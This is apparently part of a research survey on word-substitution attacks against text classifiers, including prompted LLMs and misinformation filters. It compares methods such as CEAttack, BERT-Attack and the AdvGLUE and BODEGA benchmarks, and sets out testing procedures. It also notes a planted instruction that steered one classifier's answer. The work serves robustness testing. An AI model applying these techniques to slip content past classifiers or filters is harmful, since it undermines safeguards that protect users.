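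*HQA-VLAttack* (2026), which attacks models that combine text and images, uses counter-fitted vectors. To avoid antonyms, it uses BERT-Attack's method only for words that have no vector. *MSCR* (2025) pools candidates from word vectors, WordNet and a masked language model, which gives the attack more substitutes to try but also combines the errors of all three sources.

*RL-ATTACK* (November 2026) criticised TextFooler and BERT-Attack for taking candidates from outside sources that are not tuned to the victim model's weaknesses. The same criticism applies to LLM-Attack, because ChatGLM-Pro returns the same synonyms for "tired" whichever classifier is under attack, and only the search depends on the victim.

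The results for LLM-generated synonyms come mainly from models released in 2023 and 2024. Newer models should be better at picking the right word sense, matching the grammar and following the required format, which would probably make the altered texts even more natural. The attack success rate might not rise, though, because a word-vector filter would reject a good synonym from a new model as readily as one from an old model.

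### Changing only the candidate source

Wang and colleagues came close to a fair comparison by applying the same filters to all three attacks, but the attacks still differed in their number of candidates and how they ranked words. A stricter test would vary only the source of the synonyms.

The victim model, texts and search should be the same for every synonym source. Ranking words by deleting them or replacing them with a placeholder works well here because the order doesn't depend on the candidates. PWWS uses the candidates in its ranking, so the order would differ between sources. All candidates should be based on the original texts and saved before the attack starts.

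A comparison of synonym sources should include WordNet, counter-fitted vectors, ConCat and an LLM. The LLM should be tested twice, with the same prompt except that one version leaves out the sentence containing the word. The difference between the two results would show how much the context helps, and so how much a reusable synonym list would lose by omitting it.

Each source should offer the same number of candidates per word. WordNet often has only two or three, so the tester needs one run with every source limited to three and another with 15 from each of the larger sources. *SLAM* (2026), which tests ways of removing hidden marks from machine-written text, illustrates the problem with unequal comparisons. Its WordNet attack tried to replace 30% of the words but kept any word without a synonym, while its BERT attack replaced a full 30% of the longer words. The BERT versions got worse quality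 scores. *SLAM* attributes this partly to BERT's tendency to choose common, vaguer words, but BERT also changed more of the text, so the two causes can't be separated using these scores.

The main run should leave out the word-vector filter, because it favours candidates that come from word vectors. It can keep the rules on stop words, names and parts of speech, together with a cap on the number of changes. A second run with the filter would show how many valid successes it removes from each source. If an LLM checks validity during the search, it should be a different LLM from the one that generated the synonyms, since a model may accept too many of its own suggestions.

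People should then label a random sample of each source's successes, without knowing which source produced them. Confirming a difference as large as 89% versus 78% takes about 180 texts per source, roughly four times as many as Wang and colleagues seem to have used. The main result for each source is its valid success rate when all sources have the same query budget, reported with the share of texts that looked altered and the cost of generating the candidates.

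## Testing large language models used as classifiers

Most of the victim models discussed so far were trained for one task. A BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews, for example, always returns a probability for "positive" and another for "negative". Many classifiers are now LLMs that have had no such training. The user writes an instruction and lists the labels, and the model writes its answer as text. The prompt is called few-shot if it includes a few examples and zero-shot if it includes none. Candidate substitutions and filters work as before, but the search and the scoring have to change.

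### What changes with a prompted model

Someone who runs an open model can read the probability it gives to each label word, so TextFooler works much as it does on BERT. A hosted model may return just the written answer, and then only the label-only attacks described earlier are possible.

The model's answer may also fit none of the labels. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* gives the example of a model that answers "Happy" when the list of emotions contains "Joy" but not "Happy". Its attack handles this by sorting the answers to 50 texts into a few broad groups and training a surrogate model on the groups. However, it counts any change of answer as a success, so a change from "Joy" to "Happy" would count. A tester should decide before the attack which answers map to which label, and separately report answers that map to none.

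The instruction and the form of the question also affect the result. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that LLMs score the same text differently when the prompt specifies a different rating scale. A small shift can change the category. For example, if texts scoring below about a third of the scale count as "not toxic", a move from 0.30 to 0.36 changes the label. When Lan and colleagues attacked the decision model Jev on exam questions, 64.1% of the attacks succeeded if Jev chose one answer from the list, compared with 39.6% if it judged each answer separately. Both figures include only texts that passed the researchers' label check.

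An LLM can also give different answers to the same prompt. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces this variation but doesn't remove it, partly because a hosted service processes requests in changing batches. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different completions. A one-word label varies less than a long completion. According to *M-GATE* (2026), the variation that remains at temperature 0 affects the few items where two answers are almost equally likely. This is a problem for attack tests because an attack that stops at the first wrong answer tends to produce items of this kind. Some models don't let users set the temperature, which is why *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) repeated its runs of GPT-5.

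Finally, each query costs more. TextFooler uses 357 queries per AG News item, so attacking 500 items would take about 178,000 calls, each including the full instruction and any examples.

### Asking the model how sure it is

*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) uses the model's stated confidence in place of the missing probability. Its attack, CEAttack, prompts the model twice for every altered text. It first prompts for several guesses at the label, 20 on most datasets. It then repeats those guesses in a second prompt and has the model rate its confidence in each, from "highest" to "lowest".

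CEAttack converts the ratings to points, from 5 for "highest" down to 1 for "lowest", and adds them up for each label. Leaving out some small constants, the score of a label c is

score(c) = points for c / points for all labels

Suppose a model makes four guesses about a review. Three are "positive", rated high, medium and medium, and one is "negative", rated low. "Positive" gets 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 points and "negative" gets 2, so the score for "positive" is 10/12, or 0.83. After the attack swaps a word, the ratings for "positive" drop to medium, medium and low, and "negative" rises to medium. The score is now 8/11, or 0.73. The label hasn't changed, but the lower score shows that the swap helped the attack.

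CEAttack uses a simple search. It picks up to five words at random, tries synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, and keeps a swap if it lowers the score of the current label. Unlike SSPAttack and TextHoaxer, it starts from the original text.

Formento and colleagues attacked LLaMA 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) with 500 texts each from SST-2, AG News and StrategyQA. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that take some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. An attack counted as successful only if the altered text had a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.84 to the original. The self-prompted baseline, from *An LLM can Fool Itself*, prompts the victim model to rewrite the text with synonyms up to 20 times, without using the results of earlier attempts. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

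| Victim and dataset | Self-prompted | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | CEAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3, SST-2 | 2.2% | 8.4% (171) | 9.7% (83) | 19.7% (26) |
| LLaMA 3, AG News | 0.3% | 19.4% (100) | 26.7% (153) | 30.7% (42) |
| LLaMA 3, StrategyQA | 1.7% | 24.7% (52) | 29.7% (20) | 45.7% (11) |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 3.6% | 16.1% (184) | 14.1% (73) | 17.9% (25) |
| Mistral, AG News | not reported | 26.4% (77) | 20.0% (159) | 38.3% (43) |
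| Mistral, StrategyQA | 1.2% | 26.2% (46) | 31.0% (21) | 39.3% (11) |

CEAttack had the highest success rate in every comparison, though its lead over TextHoaxer on Mistral's film reviews is small and could be due to chance. The models' stated confidence differed from their real accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points on average, which is close enough to guide a search.

The savings in queries are less clear. In attacks on LLaMA 3 using film reviews, SSPAttack averaged 11 queries per text and CEAttack averaged 22, counting failed attacks. The paper also seems to count CEAttack's two prompts as one query. When CEAttack could try only one synonym for each of five words, it averaged 5.7 queries per news item, which is consistent with one query for the original and one for each altered text. If so, CEAttack called the model about twice as many times as the table shows.

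The high success rates on StrategyQA also need careful interpretation, because both models answered only about 60% of the original questions correctly, and guessing would get about 50%. Many of the right answers were probably close to guesses, so almost any change to the wording could have reversed them.

Formento and colleagues tried several variations. Ranking words by how much deleting them changed the confidence score, instead of picking them at random, raised the success rate against LLaMA 3 on film reviews from 19.7% to 28.3%, but took ten more queries per success. Asking for one guess and a confidence score between 0 and 1 was simpler but less effective, with success rates of 16.7% on the reviews and 25.9% on StrategyQA. Asking the same question 20 times and counting the answers also gives an estimate of confidence. For LLaMA 3, this estimate was more accurate on the reviews and the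 news but less accurate on StrategyQA, and it takes 20 calls for every altered text.

These success rates also count attacks that produce invalid texts. In one review, an attack changed "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed at young women". The score for "negative" rose from 0.13 to 0.78, but the new phrase is very unnatural English, and "blithely" doesn't convey the praise in "refreshingly".

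### Showing a large model texts that fooled a small one

A tester can avoid most of the cost of attacking a large model by attacking a small one and then giving the altered texts to the large one. Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025), in *Precision vs. Perturbation*, did this in Ukrainian, with versions of TextFooler and BERT-Attack adapted to the language. They attacked three fine-tuned models on product reviews (one to five stars), news headlines (five topics) and posts on the messaging service Telegram (manipulative or not). For each combination of model, dataset and attack, they then gave GPT-4o 200 of the altered texts that had fooled the smaller model, using a few-shot prompt.

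| Attack | Dataset | GPT-4o, original texts | GPT-4o, altered texts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | reviews | 44.0% | 29.0% | 15.0 |
| TextFooler | headlines | 61.8% | 61.0% | 0.8 |
| TextFooler | Telegram posts | 80.0% | 73.1% | 6.9 |
| BERT-Attack | reviews | 28.8% | 21.0% | 7.8 |
| BERT-Attack | headlines | 62.8% | 52.0% | 10.8 |
| BERT-Attack | Telegram posts | 72.0% | 64.2% | 7.8 |

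The abstract gives the range as 6.9 to 15.0 points, which leaves out the drop of 0.8 on headlines. It also reports that the attacks lowered the small models' accuracy by up to 40.27 points. The GPT-4o and small-model figures measure different things, so they don't show that GPT-4o is about three times as robust. The 40.27 points are the fall in one model's accuracy over a whole test set of reviews, after an attack aimed at that model. GPT-4o was tested only on texts that had already fooled a smaller model, and nobody searched for words that would fool GPT-4o itself.

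The altered texts were made to fool the small models, which scored zero on them by construction. GPT-4o still classified between 21% and 73% of them correctly, so most of the damage didn't transfer to GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o's answers often differed from the star ratings even on the original reviews, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. About 71% of the reviews in the dataset have five stars, a pattern the small models could learn in training, whereas GPT-4o was given four examples.

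Lan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. They altered texts by changing characters, words or whole sentences, using Jev's probabilities to guide the search, and counted an attack as successful if any altered version of a text worked. Across all tasks, the attacks succeeded against Jev on 69.7% of the texts, or 36.6% after the label check. The same altered texts had success rates of 39% to 52% against five other decision models before the check and 13% to 23% after it. As with the older networks, altered texts work best on the model they were made for, so trying them on other models is only an easy first test.

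### Rewriting with feedback

In late 2025, Sultana and colleagues found that attacks on LLM classifiers succeeded far more often when they adapted to the classifier's answers. They tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as zero-shot classifiers of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. The method from *An LLM can Fool Itself*, which doesn't adapt, succeeded on at most 1.2% of the texts, even with its quality filters switched off. When an LLM instead rewrote each text over several rounds, using feedback on whether the last version had worked, the success rate was between 25% and 100%, depending on the task and model.

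These rewrites change far more than a few words, so they don't test whether a classifier resists synonym substitution. Sultana and colleagues also acknowledge that many rewrites softened the text. Hateful messages became less aggressive, and spam often lost its links and phone numbers, so a classifier may be right to stop flagging them. The gap between the two methods still supports the finding from CEAttack that feedback matters more than the number of attempts.

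### Do larger and newer models resist synonym swaps better?

Formento and colleagues provide the closest comparison, running CEAttack on LLaMA 3 and GPT-4o with 20 synonyms per word for both. The attack succeeded on 25.9% of film reviews against LLaMA 3 and 14.6% against GPT-4o. On AG News the rates were 24.6% and 9.2%, and on StrategyQA they were 60.0% and 29.7%. Each rate is based on only about 100 texts, but the rate for GPT-4o was lower on all three datasets. With 50 synonyms per word, more words and a ranking by deletion, the attack's success rates against GPT-4o rose to 28.4%, 14.8% and 36.8%, in the same order. On AG News, this version needed 412 queries per success, and the whole run took about 26 hours.

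Fine-tuned BERT does far worse than GPT-4o. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and particle swarm against BERT on IMDB, and all four succeeded on 97% to 100% of the reviews. The paper's own word-substitution attack succeeded about as often. Five English teachers labelled 100 of the texts it produced, and on average gave 95.6 of them the original label. Part of the gap between BERT and GPT-4o comes from differences in testing, because IMDB reviews are long, the attacks on BERT had access to its output probabilities, and some of them used looser filters.

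Newer LLMs are still sensitive to wording. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reworded the exam questions in MMLU without searching for changes that would lower accuracy. Changing words lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, compared with 1.6 points for changing sentence structure. The ranking of the models barely changed, and whether larger models were more robust depended on the task.

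*Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) disguised maths problems as coding tasks and had GPT-5-Nano classify them. The model was right on 93% when the disguise changed only words, 64% when it also changed the structure, and 34% when it changed the type of text. This decline is partly by design, because the researchers had used GPT-5-Nano and GPT-5 to check that the disguises became harder. Still, the 93% suggests that changing words alone is a weak disguise against a small current model.

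A model's size does not reliably predict its robustness. Lan and colleagues tested 30 models on altered texts chosen because they fooled several models in a group of six, and the other 24 all made errors too. GLiNER2.5-Decide-340M, which is about the size of BERT-large, had the lowest error rate, 11.4%. But when the text contained a planted instruction such as "Select the answer 'positive'", the same model gave the attacker's chosen answer in 55.3% of cases, a weakness that a word-substitution test would have missed.

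The evidence suggests that LLMs resist blind synonym swaps well, and that GPT-4o resists guided ones better than an 8-billion-parameter model does. Most measurements of the newest models use texts prepared in advance, so they probably understate what a guided attack could do.

### Errors and fair changes of judgement

Synonyms often differ in strength or tone, and a capable LLM may respond to the difference. *CluCERT* cites an example of this as evidence of fragility. The original sentence said an airline's response to delays was "thoughtful and showed genuine concern for passengers", and an LLM called the sentence positive. When "polite" replaced "thoughtful", the LLM's answer changed to "mixed". A polite response is less warm than a thoughtful one, so some readers would make the same change, although "negative" would have been an error.

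Fine-grained labels make the problem worse. In the Ukrainian reviews, the swaps that most often changed a model's prediction included replacing "good" with "not bad" and "wonderful" with "good". If the model then lowers its prediction from five stars to four, the new prediction is arguably correct. Mudryi and Ignatenko found that only 36% to 51% of the replacements made by the two full attacks preserved both grammar and meaning. Some of the others, such as "milk" for "cookie" in a favourable review, still left the correct label unchanged.

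*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that score texts. It counts any swap that increases the score as a failure, but acknowledges that many of these small increases may be reasonable.

The human label check described earlier can distinguish the two cases if people get the same instruction and the same labels as the model. If people change their label from "positive" to "mixed" about as often as the model does, the swap changed the text's sentiment and the model's new label reflects that. For star ratings, it also helps to report how far the prediction moved, since a drop from five stars to one is much harder to justify than a drop to four.

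### Correcting for answer variation

An attack gives a variable model many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model answers a certain review wrongly in 1% of runs, whatever the wording. An attack that tries 50 altered versions will see at least one wrong answer with probability

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

and will report a success although no synonym had any effect.

When Formento and colleagues raised the temperature from about 0 to 0.7, CEAttack's success rate rose from 38.3% to 78.4% against Mistral on AG News texts, and from 19.7% to 35.8% against LLaMA 3 on film reviews. Chance errors are one likely reason. Temperature must also have other effects, because SSPAttack's success rate fell on both datasets for both models.

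Repeating the clean query once and subtracting its error rate is not enough, because the attack had dozens of chances and the clean text had one. The tester needs fresh answers to the final texts:

1. Fix the prompt, the examples, the list of labels, the rule for reading answers and the exact model version. Use the temperature that the real system uses, and save every answer.
2. Query each original text several times and attack only those that the model usually gets right. Report how many this leaves out.
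3. Run the attack as usual and keep the final text from each reported success.
4. Send each of these texts and its original ten more times, alternating between them in case the service changes during the test.
5. For each pair, subtract the original's share of wrong answers from the altered text's share.

If a is the share of wrong answers for an altered text, r is the share for its original, and N is the number of texts attacked, then

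corrected success rate = (sum of a − r over the reported successes) / N

For example, suppose an attack on 100 texts reports 30 successes. In the fresh queries, the model misclassifies the 30 altered texts 70% of the time and their originals 10% of the time. The corrected rate is 30 × (0.70 − 0.10) / 100, or 18%. Altered texts whose original label people no longer accept should count as zero in the sum.

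Querying these 30 pairs afresh takes 600 calls, far fewer than the attack. Repeating the whole test with two or three differently worded instructions takes more calls, but it shows whether the weakness is in the model or specific to one prompt.

Lan and colleagues used two controls that are also worth copying. They reran the unchanged texts, and they tried ordinary paraphrases not chosen to cause errors. On Jev, the combined attacks changed more answers than the reruns did in all 16 groups of tasks, and after the label check they also changed more answers than the paraphrases did in all 16.

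## Running a benchmark and comparing results fairly

Testers can measure a classifier's resistance to word substitutions with a live attack or a fixed set of altered texts. A live attack runs a recipe such as TextFooler against each victim model and searches for substitutions that fool that model. The texts in a fixed set were altered in advance, usually to fool other models, and the victim model only has to classify them.

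Testing a model on a fixed set of 1,000 altered news items takes 1,000 queries, while a live attack on as many items can take hundreds of thousands. Every model also gets the same texts, and people only have to check them once. However, altered texts work best on the model they were made for, so a fixed set tends to make other models look more robust than a live attack would. A fixed set also becomes less reliable over time, because developers may train on the published texts, deliberately or not, and a model that has learned them can still fail on new ones. A high score on an old set is therefore weak evidence of robustness, although a low score still reveals a weakness.

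### Live attacks with TextAttack and OpenAttack

TextAttack, a free Python library, had 16 attack recipes and 82 pretrained models when Morris and colleagues introduced it in 2020. To test another classifier, the user writes a short wrapper that takes a list of texts and returns a score for each label. The user then runs a single command that specifies the recipe, the model and the number of texts to attack.

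Users can also build an attack from separate parts. One example in TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* uses a beam search of width 4 and takes candidate words from word vectors. It allows at most two changed words, requires a word similarity of at least 0.8 and includes a part-of-speech check. Building attacks this way makes fair comparisons easier because a tester can change one part and keep the rest the same.

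TextAttack stores the model's output for every text it has tried, so a search that returns to a text doesn't need to call the model again. This made the genetic attack five times as fast. It also means that researchers who publish a query count should state whether it includes repeats.

The documentation has some errors. One example is described as an attack on a model that detects duplicate questions, but its command loads a model trained on a different dataset, CoLA. The entry for BERT-Attack includes a line copied from BAE. Testers should rely instead on the settings the program prints when it runs.

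OpenAttack, released in 2021, also provides ready-made attacks and lets users add their own attacks and victim models. It includes PWWS, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and particle swarm, along with attacks that change characters or rewrite whole sentences.

### AdvGLUE, a fixed set of altered texts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a fixed set, AdvGLUE, from five tasks in GLUE, a widely used collection of English language tests. One task is to classify film reviews (SST-2). The other four involve pairs of texts, for example deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

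The AdvGLUE test set has 4,978 texts from 14 attack methods. TextFooler, BERT-Attack and the particle swarm attack with HowNet produced 1,251 of them, about a quarter. The rest have typos, reworded or added sentences, or several kinds of change at once, or were written by people. The overall score therefore doesn't measure resistance to synonym substitution alone, but the paper also reports scores for each type of attack.

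The researchers attacked three models: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They kept an altered text only if it also fooled the other two models, which partly offsets the usual weakness of fixed sets. They then removed texts in which a word-level attack had changed more than 15% of the words.

Five crowd workers labelled each remaining text. To qualify, they had to label at least 85% of a batch of 20 ordinary examples correctly. An altered text stayed in the set if at least four of the five chose its original label. This screening did not cover the human-written examples or those with added distractions.

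According to the abstract, around 90% of the altered texts change the meaning or mislead human annotators. This claim is overstated because automatic filters removed most of the rejected texts before anyone read them. The table shows what happened to every 100 successful attacks on SST-2 reviews.

| | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Particle swarm | TextBugger (mostly typos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not fool the other models | 64 | 67 | 59 | 65 |
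| Changed too many words | 11 | 12 | 15 | 22 |
| Too little agreement between people | 11 | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| People agreed on a different label | 5 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Kept | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

People read about a quarter of the TextFooler texts and rejected 63% of those. They also rejected 52% of the BERT-Attack texts and 22% of the TextBugger texts they read. These rates are strong evidence that many word substitutions spoil a text, but the rejection rule was strict. The qualified workers labelled 89.2% of ordinary reviews correctly, so if they made mistakes independently, about 9% of unaltered reviews would have failed the same test.

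The workers judged only the labels of the texts, so some of the writing in the set is clumsy. In one review, BERT-Attack changed "far less funny than the original" to "far smaller funny than the original". In a question about people who have influenced your life, the particle swarm attack changed "influenced" to "infected".

In the next table, the first two columns of scores average all five tasks. The last three include only texts from the named attack.

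| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | TextFooler texts | BERT-Attack texts | Particle swarm texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 42.0 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 43.1 | 48.0 | 46.3 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 56.5 | 60.5 | 49.8 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 59.8 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 73.5 | 70.4 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 65.1 | 68.0 | 65.3 |

On the film reviews alone, BERT scored 33.0%, well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, because the researchers had selected many of the texts for having fooled another copy of BERT. The scores are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often an attack would succeed. The comparison also disadvantages BERT and RoBERTa. ELECTRA had the highest GLUE score in the table and the second-lowest AdvGLUE score, so accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to robustness.

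These scores only cover models up to 2021, so they give no baseline for current LLMs. Official testing requires uploading the model to a server that holds the hidden test set. Someone who can only query a hosted model can't do this and has to use the public development set. That set has only 148 film reviews, so scores on it have a margin of error of about 8 points. The reviews have also been public since 2021, so a recent model may have seen them in training.

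### BODEGA, for misinformation classifiers

BODEGA is a live benchmark built on OpenAttack. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion designed it to imitate someone trying to get misleading content past a filter (*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, 2023). It has about 400 texts for each of four tasks: recognising news from heavily partisan sources, propaganda in single sentences, claims that the supplied evidence refutes, and Twitter threads that start with a rumour.

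In BODEGA, the attacker sees the label and its score, knows the general type of model and has the training data. The benchmark records queries but doesn't limit them, because real services vary too much for a single limit.

Most tests set a minimum similarity and then measure how often the attack succeeds. BODEGA instead gives each altered text a score:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

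Confusion is 1 if the model's label changed and 0 if it didn't. Semantic similarity is the score from BLEURT, a program trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of single-character edits to the length of the longer text.

Suppose an attack changes "approaching" to "coming" in the headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" This takes seven character edits in a text of 67 characters, so the character similarity is 1 − 7/67, or 0.90. If the label changes and BLEURT gives 0.85 (an invented figure), the score is 1 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.76. The final result is the average over all texts, counting each failed attack as zero.

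The character term suits attacks that imitate typos, but it penalises good synonyms that are spelled differently. For example, "warm" would score higher than "balmy" as a replacement for "war", although neither is a synonym. A single score also doesn't distinguish an attack that often fails from one that damages the text, so testers should report the three parts as well.

The next table gives the average score over four victim models, with queries per text in brackets.

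| Attack | Partisan news | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 0.56 (910) | 0.46 (76) | 0.57 (153) | 0.25 (860) |
| Genetic attack | 0.38 (1,741) | 0.49 (887) | 0.52 (846) | 0.24 (2,605) |
| PWWS | 0.37 (2,052) | 0.46 (132) | 0.48 (226) | 0.21 (1,107) |
| TextFooler | 0.34 (793) | 0.41 (62) | 0.46 (110) | 0.18 (654) |
| Particle swarm | 0.19 (309) | 0.41 (100) | 0.44 (145) | 0.12 (330) |
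| BAE | 0.36 (589) | 0.14 (33) | 0.35 (79) | 0.10 (311) |

BERT-Attack had the highest BODEGA score on three of the four tasks. The score doesn't measure whether the original label still applies, so even high-scoring texts need a human check. The researchers read the 20 highest-scoring texts for each task from BERT-Attack's run against a small recurrent network. In 14 of the 80, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of those were rumours and five were fact-checking claims, where the attack often changed a name or a number.

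BODEGA runs attacks in two modes. In untargeted mode, any change of label counts as a success, even if it corrects the model's mistake on the original text. In targeted mode, the attack uses only misleading texts that the model correctly flagged and tries to get them accepted, which is what a real attacker would want.

The choice of mode affects the paper's best-known finding, that larger models can be easier to fool. The table gives the highest score among the benchmark's eight attacks against BERT and against Gemma, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The researchers had trained both models on each task.

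| Task | BERT, untargeted | Gemma, untargeted | BERT, targeted | Gemma, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The abstract's figure of up to 27% more successful attacks on Gemma comes from targeted fact-checking, where the score rose from 0.41 to 0.52. Gemma was much harder to fool on partisan news in both modes, and somewhat harder on propaganda in untargeted mode. The targeted propaganda scores come from at most about 120 sentences, too few for a gap of 0.03 to mean much. These results are enough to conclude that a larger model isn't reliably safer, but not that it is generally weaker.

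BODEGA has since become a common test for attacks on misinformation classifiers. Przybyła and colleagues used it to evaluate TREPAT, and a 2024 competition added a fifth dataset, on COVID-19 misinformation. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry in that competition, aimed to maximise the BODEGA score and varied its attack by dataset. This approach is sensible in a competition, but a winning score then partly reflects how well the attack suits BLEURT and the character term.

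### Bangla and Ukrainian

English recipes depend on resources that many languages lack. TextAttack includes recipes for French, Spanish and Chinese, but testers working in other languages usually have to replace the synonym source, the sentence encoder and the program that handles grammar.

The Bangla benchmark by Ahmed and colleagues covers five models and four sentiment datasets, with texts labelled positive, negative or neutral. It compares TextFooler and BAE with three attacks written for Bangla, which paraphrase the text, translate it into English and back, or replace one word at a time. MuRIL, a model trained on several Indian languages, was the hardest to fool. TextFooler's success rate was 20.6% against MuRIL and 39.6% against BanglishBERT, which is designed for Bangla mixed with English.

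Some figures are hard to interpret because the models had already trained on adversarial examples. The new word-swap attack succeeded on 0.2% of texts, compared with 26% to 31% in an earlier trial against a single model without that training. The training may explain the lower rate, or the two tests may have differed in some other way. Each model was also trained only once, so the results don't show how much the ranking would vary between training runs.

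Mudryi and Ignatenko had to rebuild much of TextFooler for Ukrainian. The language has no counter-fitted vectors, and in ordinary word vectors the 15 nearest neighbours of the word for "good" included "not good" and "bad". They used a synonym dictionary with about 15,000 entries instead.

The dictionary mostly lists base forms, but Ukrainian words change their endings with case, number and gender. A program had to give each synonym the same form as the word it replaced, and it sometimes chose the wrong ending. Even a correctly inflected noun can cause errors if its gender differs from the original's, because the adjectives that modify it also need new endings.

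A masked language model handles endings better because it uses the rest of the sentence. For example, it replaced "cookie" with "milk", which was grammatical because both Ukrainian words are neuter. The dictionary's replacements could have the wrong sense. The "teams" of Formula 1 became "commands" because one Ukrainian word covers both.

The researchers also changed BERT-Attack to allow only whole-word replacements, because combining word pieces rarely produced valid Ukrainian words. The table shows the models' accuracy, with queries per text in brackets.

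| Dataset and model | Before | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Ukr-RoBERTa | 76.3% | 36.0% (113) | 63.3% (30) |
| Reviews, XLM-RoBERTa | 77.9% | 49.7% (127) | 67.3% (32) |
| Telegram posts, Ukr-RoBERTa | 81.4% | 47.7% (343) | 58.4% (104) |
| Telegram posts, XLM-RoBERTa | 80.1% | 47.4% (331) | 61.5% (109) |

TextFooler was more effective than BERT-Attack in Ukrainian, although BERT-Attack had been slightly more effective in the English tests in its own paper. The adapted TextFooler could try up to 200 synonyms per word, while the adapted BERT-Attack rejected any candidate to which its language model gave a low probability. So the result doesn't show that dictionaries work better than masked language models in Ukrainian.

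Mudryi and Ignatenko also tried a simpler test that needs no search. They took the 1,000 most common words, tried every listed synonym one at a time in each text, and kept the most harmful swap. These swaps lowered accuracy on reviews by 9 to 13 points. The test is a useful first step in any language because two testers with the same synonym list should get the same result.

Their news results give two different accuracies for Ukr-RoBERTa before the attack: 88.6% in the TextFooler results and 98.8% in the BERT-Attack results. This discrepancy affects comparisons. TextFooler lowered accuracy to 73.2%, which is a success rate of 17% if the starting accuracy was 88.6% and 26% if it was 98.8%.

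### How recipes with the same name differ

Two papers can report results for "BERT-Attack" and mean noticeably different attacks:

| Version | Candidates per word | Words that BERT splits | Similarity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 48 | combines the pieces | whole text, varies by dataset; antonym filter for sentiment |
| TextAttack in 2020 | 48 | combines the pieces | whole text, at least 0.2 |
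| AdvGLUE | 48 | not stated | single words, at least 0.4 |
| BODEGA | not stated | does not combine them | not stated |
| Ukrainian version | up to 128 | whole words only | single words, at least 0.33 |

TextAttack now uses 8 candidates by default, as mentioned earlier, so even the library's name isn't enough to identify the attack.

TextFooler's minimum word similarity also varies. Jin and colleagues give 0.7, TextAttack uses 0.5, and AdvGLUE used 0.8 for sentiment and 0.7 for its other tasks. The sentence similarity thresholds of 0.84 in TextAttack and 0.878 in Chiang and Lee's list define the same filter, but only the second is a cosine.

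BAE has a similar problem that seems to have gone unnoticed. The recipe that Morris and colleagues printed in 2020 requires a cosine of at least 0.936338023. This is 1 − 0.2/π, which looks like the BAE paper's threshold of 0.8 after the angle correction that TextAttack applies to TextFooler. But the recipe applies the corrected threshold to a cosine, which allows an angle of about 21 degrees. Applied to the angle, the same threshold would allow only 11 degrees, while a plain cosine of 0.8 would allow 37. Anyone comparing BAE results should check which of these three limits each paper used.

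TextAttack's version of PWWS omits the named-entity swap because, according to its documentation, that step requires the full dataset and its correct labels in advance.

Morris and colleagues compared their versions with the published results. The table gives success rates, with the share of words changed in brackets.

| Attack, victim and dataset | Original paper | TextAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack, LSTM, IMDB | 97.0% (14.7%) | 73.0% (4.0%) |
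| BAE, BERT, MR | 48.3% | 61.5% (15.2%) |
| Particle swarm, BERT, SNLI | 78.9% (11.7%) | 91.8% (6.2%) |
| TextFooler, BERT, IMDB | 85.0% (6.1%) | 100.0% (7.2%) |
| TextFooler, BERT, AG News | 86.7% (22.0%) | 79.5% (23.5%) |

Some of the gaps have known causes. The genetic attack in this comparison is a faster version with a stricter language-model filter. The particle swarm recipe merges three synonym lists that the original paper kept separate, so it has more candidates. The victim models were also different trained copies, and TextAttack's IMDB results come from only 100 reviews. Differences of 10 points or more between versions of one attack are common in the table. Researchers who propose a new attack should therefore rerun the older one themselves, because a 5-point lead over a published figure may come entirely from such details.

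### A procedure for fair comparisons

1. **Choose the texts.** Draw at least 500 test texts at random, save their identifiers and use the same ones throughout. With 500 texts, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Keep very short and very long texts unless the real system would reject them.
2. **Attack only texts that the model classifies correctly.** Report its accuracy on this sample, not on the full test set. When comparing models, also give the results for the texts that all of them got right, since a more accurate model may otherwise face harder texts.
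3. **Change one thing at a time.** To compare searches, keep the candidates and filters the same, as Yoo and colleagues did. To compare candidate sources, keep the search, the filters and the number of candidates the same. To compare models, keep the whole attack the same.
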